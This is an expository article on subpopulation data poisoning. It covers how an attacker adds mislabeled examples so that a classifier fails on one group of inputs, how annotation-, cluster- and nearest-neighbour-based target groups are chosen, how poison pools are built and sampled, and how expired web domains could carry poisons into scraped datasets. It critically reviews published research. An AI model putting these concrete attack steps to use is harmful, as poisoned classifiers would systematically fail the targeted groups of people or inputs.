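# Subpopulation data poisoning: attacks that make a classifier fail on a whole group of similar inputs

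## How training data can be used to attack a classifier

In subpopulation data poisoning, an attacker adds a small number of bad examples to the training data of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes). The trained classifier then gets one group of related inputs wrong but handles everything else about as well as it would have without the attack. It makes these errors on ordinary photographs, reviews or records, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with them.

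Jagielski, Hand and Oprea introduced subpopulation poisoning in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, a short workshop paper at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They trained a small neural network on 7,841 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adding 78 bad records, just under 1% of the total, cut the network's accuracy on one cluster of people from 100% to under 8%. Jagielski, Severi, Pousette Harger and Oprea (2020) extended the attack to photographs, faces and film reviews in a much longer paper with the same title. The computer-security conference ACM CCS published the final version in 2021.

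### Loss, features and transfer learning

A training set is a list of $n$ examples, $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. For any input, the classifier puts out a probability for each class, and these probabilities depend on its parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training means looking for parameters that make a quantity called the loss small. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the label, averaged over the examples:

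$$L(\theta, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An example has a loss of about 0.1 if the model gives its label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01. The training program repeatedly makes the small change to each parameter that would lower the average loss fastest, and it does this many thousands of times.

The formula doesn't depend on whether a label is true. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the example has a large loss as long as the classifier calls it a cat, and it pushes up the score for "dog" about ten times as hard as an example whose label already has a probability of 0.9. Training therefore changes the parameters to make "dog" more likely for that photograph, which usually makes "dog" more likely for similar photographs too.

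Similarity here depends on how the network represents its inputs. A neural network passes an input $x$ through a series of layers. All the layers except the last make up the feature extractor, $\phi$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. The space of these lists is called the feature space, and the distance between two inputs there measures how dissimilar they are. Two photographs of the same car from different angles can be close together in feature space even if they share almost no pixels. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, $W\phi(x) + b$, so the boundaries between classes in feature space are flat.

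Training the whole network from scratch (end-to-end training) takes a lot of data. Transfer learning needs much less because it starts from a network already trained on a large general dataset. One version keeps the feature extractor fixed and trains only a new last layer. Another version, fine-tuning, adjusts every layer and takes more computation. Jagielski and colleagues did both with VGG-16, an image network pre-trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, which they adapted to tell men's faces from women's. VGG-16 has 4,096 features, so a last layer for two classes has about 8,000 parameters, while fine-tuning adjusts 134 million.

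If the victim trains only the last layer, each input's position in feature space is fixed, so poisoned examples can only shift or tilt a flat decision boundary. If the victim also fine-tunes the earlier layers, poisoned examples can change those positions too.

### Putting poisons into the data

A poison is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. Write $A$ for the victim's learning algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is the classifier that comes out of clean training. The attacker prepares a set $D_p$ of $m$ poisons, and the victim, without knowing it, computes $A(D \cup D_p)$ instead. The loss that the training program lowers is now

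$$L(\theta, D \cup D_p) = \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The poisons' total weight in this average is only $m/(n+m)$. For example, 150 poisons added to a training set of 25,000 images make up 0.6% of it. But if all 150 carry the same wrong label and land in one small region of feature space that held 150 clean images, half the labels in that region are wrong. In work on subpopulation attacks, the poisoning rate α is therefore the number of poisons divided by the number of clean training examples in the attacked group. In this example α is 1, regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset.

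*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that large networks cope well with a great deal of random label noise, yet tiny amounts of deliberate noise can produce errors the attacker has chosen. One reason is that random mistakes are spread thinly among many correct labels, while an attacker can concentrate mistakes on similar inputs.

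Before 2019, researchers mostly sorted poisoning attacks by three aims.

An **availability attack** is meant to make a classifier useless by lowering its accuracy on all kinds of input. In an early example described by the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block real messages. Any routine accuracy check reveals this kind of damage.

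A **targeted attack** makes the classifier get one or a few chosen inputs wrong. This is easy for an attacker who controls the training labels, because a few poisoned examples with the desired label are enough. Most research therefore assumes that the attacker can't change the labels and alters the inputs instead. This produces clean-label poisons, whose labels look right to a human.

A **backdoor attack** makes the classifier misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and doesn't affect other inputs. The attacker adds the trigger to the poisoned training examples and has to add it again to each input they want misclassified when the classifier is in use.

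A subpopulation attack falls between an availability attack and a targeted one. The attacker defines a group with a rule, called the filter function, and wants errors on all its members, including ones the attacker has never seen. NIST classes it as targeted poisoning, as does the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). That seems to fit the attacker's intent, though "targeted" usually suggests a short list of known inputs.

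### What the attacker can do and know

In the basic form of the attack, the attacker can only add examples to the training set, with labels of their choosing. They can't delete or edit the victim's examples, interfere with the training program, or alter inputs once the classifier is in use. They can't see the training set or the model's parameters, but they have auxiliary data, which consists of separate examples from the same distribution as the victim's training data. To avoid being noticed, they must keep the number of poisoned examples small relative to the whole dataset.

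The attacker's knowledge of the model differs between versions of the work. In the version by Jagielski, Hand and Oprea, the attacker knows nothing about the model, including its type and how the victim trains it. (The experimenters did count each group's members in the victim's data, but only to compare attacks of equal strength.) By the 2021 version, the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, and uses it to train a stand-in network on the auxiliary data and look for groups in that network's feature space. In their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks*, Severi and Oprea (2021) therefore call the threat model "gray-box", between full knowledge and almost none.

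In one experiment, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. The attacker looks for groups with ResNet-50, while the victim fine-tunes VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 1, error on the five worst-hit groups rose by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 62 when the architectures matched. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture is helpful but not necessary, though in this experiment the attack did about three quarters less damage without it.

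Jagielski and colleagues give the attacker generous auxiliary data in their experiments. They split standard training sets evenly between the victim and the attacker, so each has the same amount of data from the same source: 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, 12,500 film reviews, or 7,000 face images. A real attacker could often find a public dataset that resembles the victim's data, but that is a weaker match than data from the same source. Severi and Oprea suggest that samples from a powerful generative model could in theory replace the auxiliary data. This is probably easier now than it was in 2021, but it is unclear how well the attack would work with generated samples.

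The strongest assumption behind these attacks is that the attacker can get wrongly labeled examples into the training set. If a hospital trains on its own records and its own staff label them, an outsider has no obvious way to do this. An outsider may be able to when the data comes from the open web or from users.

### Getting in through scraped and user-supplied data

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired, and anybody can buy an expired domain and put new images there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that by spending $60 on such domains, they could have controlled about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of any one of the ten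 datasets they studied.

The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. The simplest way to make a poison is label flipping, in which the attacker leaves the input as it is and gives it a wrong label. A buyer can't change the captions, but could create the same wrong pairing by finding expired domains whose captions name the class they want and serving pictures of the target group from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues mention choosing domains by their captions, but they did not try a subpopulation attack. Models trained on LAION-400M also match images with text, which is a looser task than sorting them into fixed classes, so it is an inference that their result extends to this attack. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which partly block the attack by letting users verify that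 a downloaded image is the one originally listed.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but people have since tried. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to pick up. Its organisers want to damage language models in general, so the project resembles an availability attack, but a subpopulation attack could get poisoned data into a training set the same way.

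Older attacks used user-supplied data. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and its documented examples all involve systems that kept learning from whatever users sent them. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar files from one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that family. The VirusTotal incident comes close to a subpopulation attack, since it was meant to cause errors on one family of related files. One difference is that people who submit files to services of this sort typically can't choose the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or some other outside method.

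Later researchers have given the attacker other abilities, such as flipping the labels of examples already in the training set, as in the experiments in *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024). This requires deeper access but fewer poisons, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. To make wrong labels the majority in a group of 150 correctly labeled examples, an attacker would have to add 151 examples or flip 76 labels.

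*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) assumes an attacker who cannot control the labels. The attacker has 20 photographs of one species of bird and must use clean-label poisons. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), by contrast, the attacker has compromised the training system and flips the labels of one cluster during the last two passes through the data. Inspecting the stored dataset before training would presumably not reveal the attack.

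## Choosing the group: annotations, clusters and nearest neighbours

Before making any poisons, the attacker chooses which inputs the classifier should get wrong. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a part of the input domain whose points lie close to each other under some distance function. The attacker's filter function, $\mathcal{F}: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, returns 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others.

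The filter function also fixes how to score the attack. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the data come from, the target damage is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(A(D\cup D_p)(x)\neq y\big)-\mathbb{1}\big(A(D)(x)\neq y\big)\;\Big|\;\mathcal{F}(x)=1\Big]$$

This is the error rate on the group after poisoning, minus the error rate that clean training would have given. Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside the group, where $\mathcal{F}(x)=0$. The attack becomes a targeted attack if the filter accepts only one input, and an availability attack if it accepts every input.

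The attacker chooses the distance function that determines which inputs count as "close to each other". Jagielski and colleagues allow one that is 0 between members of the same group and 1 between members of different groups, so any set of inputs can be a subpopulation, even one chosen at random. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't make a group a good target, which depends on whether the victim's model can treat the group differently from the inputs around it.

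### Matching annotations

The most direct way to build a filter, FeatureMatch, uses annotations: facts about each example other than its label, such as a person's age or race when the label is their gender. For data in a table, Jagielski and colleagues wrote it in 2019 as

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\bigwedge_{i\in f}(x_i\in V_i)$$

Here $f$ is a list of columns, $V_i$ is the set of values the attacker accepts in column $i$, and $\bigwedge$ means that every condition must hold. To attack Black men, for example, the attacker requires "Black" in the race column and "male" in the gender column. On the census data, the researchers tried every combination of race, gender and education level, then dropped groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 records, which left 35. For the face images, they later combined five race categories with four age bands, which allows up to 20 groups.

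Gupta and colleagues built all their groups by combining yes-or-no annotations. With $m$ annotations they get $2^m$ non-overlapping groups, so three annotations give eight groups and five give 32. Some of their group definitions include the label, such as non-toxic internet comments about Buddhists.

In the census data, race and gender are among the model's inputs. A face classifier receives only pixels, so somebody has to annotate the photographs by hand or train a second model to do it. In *(A)iSpy*, the attacker trains a detector to distinguish, for example, green cars from everything else, and can then specify the target by name. The detector's task is easier than the victim model's because it only has to recognise one group. But the group then consists of whatever the detector accepts, including inputs it accepts by mistake.

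Gupta and colleagues suspect that the damage also depends on the victim's access to the annotations. They compared groups that made up about 3% of the training data. The largest model lost up to 80 percentage points of accuracy on such a group in the census data, where the defining features are explicit. The figure was around 35 for internet comments, where a few words reveal the group, and around 25 for photographs of celebrities, where the model has to infer hair color or age from the image. They offer this explanation as a conjecture, and the comparison can't confirm it because the three datasets also differ in their tasks and in the kinds of model trained on them.

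### Letting an algorithm find the groups

ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker looks for natural clusters in the auxiliary data and attacks one of them. In the 2021 version this takes four steps:

1. Train a stand-in network on the auxiliary data and record the features $\phi(x)$ that one of its layers gives for each example. The last layer before the class scores is the usual choice.
2. Shorten these lists of numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the features vary most. For CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues kept ten.
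3. Run k-means on the result. This algorithm starts with $K$ provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the centers stop moving. The usual $K$ in these experiments is 100.
4. Pick one cluster, $t$.

If $z(x)$ is the shortened feature list and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the centers, the filter function is

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\mathbb{1}\Big(\arg\min_{j}\lVert z(x)-c_j\rVert=t\Big)$$

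An input belongs to the group if its nearest center is the chosen one. The attacker can apply this rule to any new input, because it needs only the stand-in network, the PCA directions and the list of centers. The boundary between two neighbouring clusters is the flat surface halfway between their centers.

In the 2019 version, the researchers clustered the rows of the census table directly on its 57 columns, without using a neural network. Of the 100 clusters, 31 fell within the size limits they had set.

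Attackers who use ClusterMatch can choose which cluster to attack, but they don't decide what the clusters are. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to disrupt a self-driving car's recognition of street signs. If any sign will do, this person could cluster the signs and attack the most vulnerable cluster. Someone who wants to target one particular kind of stop sign has to rely on a suitable cluster happening to contain it. However, ClusterMatch nearly always did more damage than FeatureMatch where the researchers tried both.

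### Starting from one input

An attacker targeting a particular stop sign could instead use a photograph of it as a seed and find the $k$ auxiliary examples closest to the seed in feature space. Jagielski and colleagues test only FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch, but their definition also covers nearest-neighbour sets, because if every member is within a distance $r$ of the seed, no two members are more than $2r$ apart.

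A set of $k$ examples isn't yet a filter function, because it leaves open whether a new photograph belongs. The simplest fix is to measure the distance $r_k$ from the seed to its $k$-th neighbour and accept everything within that distance:

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\mathbb{1}\big(\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(s)\rVert\le r_k\big)$$

The attacker has to fix the radius once. If they searched again for the $k$ nearest inputs whenever new data arrived, the group would shrink, because with twice as much data the $k$ nearest inputs fill roughly half the volume. The radius also depends on where the seed is. In a crowded part of the feature space, the 50 nearest neighbours may all be near-copies of the seed, while the 50 nearest to an unusual photograph may have little in common.

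### The three methods on nine photographs

Suppose that the feature space has only one dimension, and that the victim's classifier calls everything below 10 a car and everything above 10 a truck. The attacker has nine photographs:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | car | car | car | car | car | car | truck | truck | truck |
| Color | red | green | blue | white | red | green | green | white | blue |

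If the attacker uses FeatureMatch to select green cars, the group consists of the photographs at 1 and 8. This is exactly the group they wanted, but its members are far apart, with three cars of other colors between them. Color defines the group precisely, but the group has no boundary in feature space. A new photograph at 7.9 would belong to it if the car were green but not if it were white.

K-means with three clusters gives centers at 1, 7 and 13, so the boundaries are at 4 and 10. The attacker can target the cars at 0, 1 and 2 or the cars at 6, 7 and 8, but not a mixture of the two. The boundaries are fixed for these centers, but running k-means again with a different $K$ would move them.

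A new photograph of a car at 4.1 lies almost midway between the two clusters of cars. ClusterMatch puts it with 6, 7 and 8. At 3.9, ClusterMatch would have put it with 0, 1 and 2, so a tiny change in one photograph's features would make the attacker target a completely different group. Retraining the stand-in network from a different random start could easily cause a change that small. The nearest-neighbour set is more stable. With $k=3$, the seed at 4.1 has neighbours at 2, 6 and 7, and the seed at 3.9 has neighbours at 1, 2 and 6, so only one of the three changes.

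This steadiness has a drawback. The radius for the seed at 4.1 is 2.9, so the group runs from 1.2 to 7.0, which cuts through both clusters and leaves correctly labeled cars at 1 and 8 just outside. These cars will pull the classifier back toward the right answer at the edges of the group.

A seed between two classes is worse. Suppose the attacker chooses a car at 9.6, whose three nearest neighbours are the cars at 8 and 7 and the truck at 12. If the attacker labels every poison "truck", the one at 12 is a correct example and makes trucks in the group less likely to be misclassified. If they flip each label separately, the poisons at 7 and 8 push the region toward "truck" while the poison at 12 pushes it toward "car". The attacker can avoid this by accepting only inputs of the seed's own class, which gives the cars at 6, 7 and 8. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues similarly clustered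 each class separately, because the attack they were testing needed targets with a single label. Strictly speaking, restricting the group to one class departs from the definition, because the filter then depends on the label as well as the input.

### When no simple boundary fits the group

The same nine photographs show why some filters are bad choices. In one dimension, a flat boundary is just a threshold. The attacker can make the victim misclassify the cars at 6, 7 and 8 by moving the threshold from 10 to 5, which changes no other prediction. Misclassifying the cars at 0, 1 and 2 requires a threshold below 0, which also labels the other three cars as trucks. (A classifier that labelled low positions as trucks and high positions as cars could get those three right, but it would misclassify all the real trucks.) The green cars at 1 and 8 have the same problem, because any threshold that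 misclassifies both also misclassifies the cars at 2, 6 and 7.

A two-dimensional sketch in the 2019 paper by Jagielski and colleagues illustrates this point with two circled groups of points. A classifier could easily get the first group wrong without harming its other predictions, but a linear classifier can't get the second group wrong without changing its predictions for a significant fraction of the data.

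The reason is general. A linear classifier gives each input a score $g(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, and the sign of the score decides the class. Suppose that a member of the group is a weighted average of same-class inputs around it:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\phi(z_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Then its score is the same weighted average of their scores, $g(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i g(z_i)$. If $g(x)$ has the wrong sign, at least one of the $g(z_i)$ must as well. If a class is spread symmetrically around the group, any flat boundary that puts the group's center on the wrong side also puts at least half of the class there. This is because the scores of each pair of opposite points average to the center's score, so at least one point in each pair is on the wrong side.

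A curved boundary can avoid this. Gupta and colleagues trained several models on synthetic two-dimensional data and poisoned one group at a rate of 2. The logistic regression model's linear boundary barely moved, because nearby groups with correct labels held it in place. The boundary of a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent around the poisoned group. The same filter function can therefore be a bad choice against one model and a good choice against another, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't tell which.

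A victim who trains only a linear last layer may still be vulnerable. In VGG-16's 4,096 dimensions, an input is much less likely to be an average of other inputs than it is in two dimensions, and a flat boundary can tilt in many more directions.

### A fixed list or a region

Researchers can score a targeted attack on its fixed list of inputs, but a filter function describes a region, so a fair test has to use members that the attacker never had. Jagielski and colleagues point to an earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on hand-picked CIFAR-10 photographs of green cars. The attack resembles FeatureMatch, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues didn't hold out any green cars for testing, so their result doesn't show whether the model failed on green cars in general or only on those photographs.

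The distinction between attacking a list of points and attacking a region of inputs isn't always sharp. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) treat a subpopulation as a subset of the inputs, and they concede that this technically makes their experiments targeted attacks on a set of points. They still prefer the subpopulation framework because of how they generate the groups, and because they design their attacks without regard to which individual members fail.

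They also had to decide how much of a group the poisoned classifier must misclassify for an attack to count as a success. At first they required it to misclassify every member, but found that a few outliers often determined how hard this was. They then lowered the requirement to half of the group. This seems reasonable for any of the three constructions, since the definition of closeness doesn't limit how far an outlier can be from the rest.

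Clean-label attacks also provide evidence that errors can spread from known inputs to unseen ones. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) used photographs of cars taken from many angles. They made five poisons whose average position in feature space was close to the average position of the known photographs of one car. When the victim trained only the last layer, using five known photographs spaced evenly around the car instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, with no extra poisons. The average of a few views evidently predicts where an unseen view will fall in feature space better than any single view does.

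This helps less when the group's members vary more. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, compared attacks on one car seen from different angles with attacks on one species of bird, whose members vary in appearance. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images in both cases and tested only on photographs the attacker hadn't used. Across four network designs, their best method succeeded on an average of 83% of the unseen views of a car but only 62% of the unseen birds.

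Clusters are useful even when the attacker has a fixed list of targets. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, an existing method of computing clean-label poisons against known targets. They attacked lists of 30 CIFAR-10 images, either all from one cluster or picked at random from one class. On average, the poisoned models misclassified 13.4% of the images on the cluster lists and 7.2% on the random lists. In a second experiment, they used a single poisoned image against lists of 30 dog photographs. The five most successful attacks on cluster lists fooled the model on 60% of the photographs on average, compared with 24% for random lists. These results don't cover unseen inputs, but they suggest that inputs close together in feature space tend to fail together, which ClusterMatch relies on.

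### Which feature space to use

To find out which representation of the images to cluster, Jagielski and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They used PCA to reduce the raw pixels and the outputs of several layers to ten dimensions each, made 100 clusters from each, and ran the label-flipping attack on the clusters. The figures below are the target damage in percentage points, averaged over the worst-hit clusters. They appear to be for a poisoning rate of 1, since the last row matches the paper's main results at that rate.

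| Source of the clusters | Five worst-hit | Ten worst-hit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| Layer 1 | 29.0 | 25.7 |
| Layer 2 | 31.3 | 27.0 |
| Layer 3 | 30.5 | 28.3 |
| Layer 4 (last) | 32.7 | 29.7 |

Jagielski and colleagues describe the increase as monotonic, although the figures for the five worst-hit clusters dip slightly at layer 3. They conclude that the representations most useful to the model are also the most useful for the attack. But nearly three quarters of the gain comes from moving from raw pixels to the first layer. With around 100 test images per cluster, a difference of one or two points between the later layers could easily be chance. The data strongly support using some learned representation instead of pixels, but only weakly support choosing the last layer over the second.

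Clusters from the last layer contain different photographs from clusters of raw pixels, so the experiment changes the groups as well as the way of attacking them. The table therefore shows which method finds easier targets. An attacker who has already chosen green cars can't make them more vulnerable by switching layers.

The number of clusters mattered much less. Jagielski and colleagues found little significant difference in the damage between 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters. Both extremes have practical drawbacks, though. With 50 clusters, each group holds about 2% of all inputs on average, so a 50-point rise in the group's error lowers overall accuracy by about one point, which the victim might notice. With 400 clusters, CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images average only 25 per cluster, and some clusters had none. An attack on a group that small would do little harm even if it worked perfectly.

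The choice of network made the largest difference. The attack did far less damage when the attacker looked for clusters with ResNet-50 and the victim used VGG-16, probably because a tight cluster in one network's feature space is spread out in the other's. The poisons would then be scattered among many correctly labelled clean images, which outweigh their effect on the classifier.

The comparison across poisoning rates is odd, though. These figures are the target damage on the five worst-hit clusters, in percentage points:

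| Clusters from | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching network | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.1 |

Doubling the poisons from a rate of 0.5 to 1 doubles the damage with a matching network, but quadrupling them makes no difference with ResNet-50 clusters. The damage is also nearly the same for the single worst-hit cluster as for the ten worst-hit. If the poisons worked by outnumbering nearby clean examples, adding more should increase the damage. Some of the 15 or 16 points may therefore have another cause, such as ordinary variation between training runs, which picking the worst clusters afterwards would exaggerate. Retraining the model without poisons and picking out its worst clusters in the same way would show how much of the damage the poisons caused.

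The results may also overstate how well the attack works when the architectures match. The attacker and the victim both started from the same VGG-16 weights, pre-trained on ImageNet, so their feature spaces were probably similar before either trained on CIFAR-10. Knowing the victim's architecture might help the attacker less if the victim had started from different weights.

### Do the clusters mean anything to a person?

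An attacker with a motive usually wants to target a group they could name. Jagielski and colleagues looked at six of the clusters that ClusterMatch found in the face images. One contained mostly older white men and another mostly older women. A third was mostly men with beards or darker skin, possibly with some white men photographed in dim light. The researchers conclude that the clusters don't match human categories perfectly but have patterns that might suit an attacker's aims.

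In the third and most informative cluster, the network may have grouped faces by something close to brightness, since beards, dark skin and poor lighting all make part of an image darker. That similarity is real, but it isn't a category anyone would set out to attack. An attacker who used this cluster to target bearded men would also hit men without beards, and would miss any bearded men whose photographs were in other clusters.

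Six examples, judged by eye, can't show how common this is. The face dataset is annotated for age, race and gender, so it would be easy to calculate how much of each cluster belongs to a single annotated group, and how much of that group the cluster captures. Without these figures, it's hard to say how often an attacker could find a cluster close enough to the group they have in mind. Gupta and colleagues chose annotations because they consider groups defined this way closer to what real attackers would want, though they accept that such groups are harder to poison.

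## Building the poison pool and sampling from it

Once the filter function is fixed, the attacker needs training examples that will make the victim's classifier fail inside it. The simplest way is to flip the labels of real examples from the auxiliary data. The version described here has four steps:

1. Average the features of the group's members in the auxiliary data. If $G$ is the set of these members, the result is the centroid, $c=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\phi(x)$.
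2. Collect the $N$ members closest to $c$. They make up the poison pool.
3. Choose one wrong label, $t$.
4. Estimate $n_G$, the number of clean examples of the group in the victim's training data. Draw $m=\alpha n_G$ examples from the pool at random, with replacement, and add each one to the training data as $(x,t)$.

Jagielski and colleagues draw $\alpha n_G$ poisons from a pool of every auxiliary example that the filter accepts, with no centroid step. The other parts come from different attacks. StingRay, an attack on single inputs from *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), starts from random examples within a set distance of the target, so that the finished poisons don't look like outliers. These examples already have the label the attacker wants, unlike those in step 2. Aghakhani and colleagues aim poisons at the average position of several photographs. No published test appears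 to combine a nearest-neighbour group, a centroid pool and sampling with replacement, so the calculations below are predictions from simple models.

The centroid of a nearest-neighbour group is usually not the seed. In the earlier example with nine photographs, the seed at 4.1 had neighbours at 2, 6 and 7, whose average is 5. The cars closest to 5 are those at 6 and 7, and the cars at 2 and 8 tie for third. Step 2 considers only members of the group so that it cannot select the car at 8, which is outside it.

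The attacker has to estimate $n_G$ from the auxiliary data. If both datasets are the same size and each should contain about 50 members, the two counts will differ by more than 10 about a third of the time. An attacker who counts 50 members and adds 50 poisons has a poisoning rate of 1.25 if the victim's dataset contains 40 members, and 0.83 if it contains 60.

### One wrong label for the whole group

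With many classes, using several wrong labels wastes poisons. Suppose the training data contain 100 correctly labeled cats from the group and the attacker adds 200 poisons. If all the poisons are labeled "dog", that label outnumbers "cat" two to one in the group. If the attacker spreads them over nine wrong labels, each label gets about 22, and "cat" remains the most common. The attacker would need more than 900 poisons to make all nine wrong labels more common than "cat".

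Giving every poison the same label also helps when the group contains two classes. In the 2019 version of the attack, Jagielski and colleagues flipped each example's own label, replacing $y$ with $1-y$. In a group of 80 cars and 20 trucks, flipping produces four "truck" poisons for every "car" poison, so "truck" becomes the majority label only after more than 100 poisons. If every poison is labeled "truck", just over 60 are enough, though the classifier still gets the 20 real trucks right.

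In the 2021 version, the researchers choose the label that gives the poisons the largest loss, which may not be the best rule. With cross-entropy, an example pushes up its label's score with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier already gives that label. The push is 0.999 for a very unlikely class with $p=0.001$ and 0.9 for a plausible runner-up with $p=0.1$. The push is about 11% stronger for the unlikely class, but the classifier has much further to move before it predicts that class.

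Attacks on single photographs suggest that this distance matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that the success rate for the same photograph varied strongly with the wrong class they chose. They also found that the size of the smallest single training step that would make a clean model give the photograph a wrong class helped predict which class was easiest. An attacker could compute the same quantity for a group on the stand-in network. Target damage counts any error, so the nearest wrong class may well be the better choice, but Jagielski and colleagues don't compare the two rules.

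### Why the poisons come from near the centroid

Jagielski and colleagues rely on the filter to keep the errors inside the group. If the filter separates the group well enough from other inputs, the learning algorithm can learn the wrong label for the group independently of everything else. Taking poisons from near the centroid adds a safety margin.

For simplicity, suppose each poison affects only inputs within distance $h$ of it, and the group fills a ball of radius $R$ around its centroid. A poison at distance $s$ from the centroid can then affect inputs up to $s+h$ from the centroid. If the pool leaves a margin of $h$ by containing only examples with $s\le R-h$, no poison affects anything outside the group. A poison at the group's edge would have close to half of its affected region outside the group.

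A linear last layer doesn't work this way. For two classes, one training step of size $\eta$ on the poisons changes the score of an input $x$, in the direction of the wrong label, by

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)+1\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label for poison $x_i$. These probabilities are close to 0 at the start of the attack, so the sum is roughly $m(\bar\phi\cdot\phi(x)+1)$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average position of the poisons. Tight and scattered pools with the same average therefore have almost the same effect at first, and this effect extends beyond nearby inputs.

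The clean data limits the collateral damage here. When the boundary moves toward correctly labeled examples outside the group, their losses rise and their gradients push it back. The pool's shape starts to matter once the classifier has learned the central poisons, whose $p_i$ is then close to 1 and whose gradients are small. A stray poison among correctly labeled outsiders still has a large loss and keeps pulling the boundary into them, and a tight pool has fewer of these strays.

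It may be hard to make the pool very tight, though. Jagielski and colleagues kept ten dimensions for CIFAR-10. If examples fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, only one in 1,024 is within half the radius of the center, and half are beyond 93% of the radius. Real clusters are probably denser in the middle than this, but an attacker with 50 auxiliary members is still unlikely to find many close to the centroid, so ranking members by distance mainly removes the outliers.

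### Drawing with replacement

Bootstrap sampling means that the attacker returns each example to the pool before drawing the next, so the same example can come up again. The chance that one draw misses a particular example is $1-1/N$, and the chance that all $m$ draws miss it is $(1-1/N)^m$. The expected number of distinct poisons is therefore

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{m}\right)$$

For a pool of 50, this is about 20 after 25 draws, 32 after 50 and 43 after 100.

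A duplicate acts as extra weight on one example. If $c_j$ is the number of times the attacker drew example $x_j$, the loss that the victim minimizes is

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j\big(-\log p_\theta(t\mid x_j)\big)\right]$$

Three copies of a poisoned example have three times the weight of one in training. This is only approximate if the training program randomly crops or mirrors images, because each copy then looks slightly different.

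Some repetition among the poisons is hard to avoid. In the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker and the victim have equal amounts of data, so about as many auxiliary examples pass the filter as the subpopulation has clean members in the training set. A poisoning rate of 2 therefore needs roughly twice as many poisons as the pool has examples.

Algorithm 2 in the 2019 paper goes through the auxiliary data, adds every example the filter accepts, and starts again from the beginning if it needs more, rather than drawing a bootstrap sample. (As printed, the algorithm checks the total only after a full pass, so a request for 60 poisons from a pool of 50 would produce 100. The text specifies exactly $m$ poisons, so the researchers' program presumably stopped at that number.) With a pool of 50 and 100 poisons, this method uses every example exactly twice, whereas a bootstrap leaves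 out about seven examples and uses two or three at least five times.

An attacker with one attempt probably does better by going through the pool in order than by drawing from it at random with replacement. One full pass reproduces the pool's average position exactly. Fifty random draws from a pool of 50 add an error about as large as the one the pool already has from being a finite sample, so the average of the poisons is only as accurate as the average of about 25 fresh examples.

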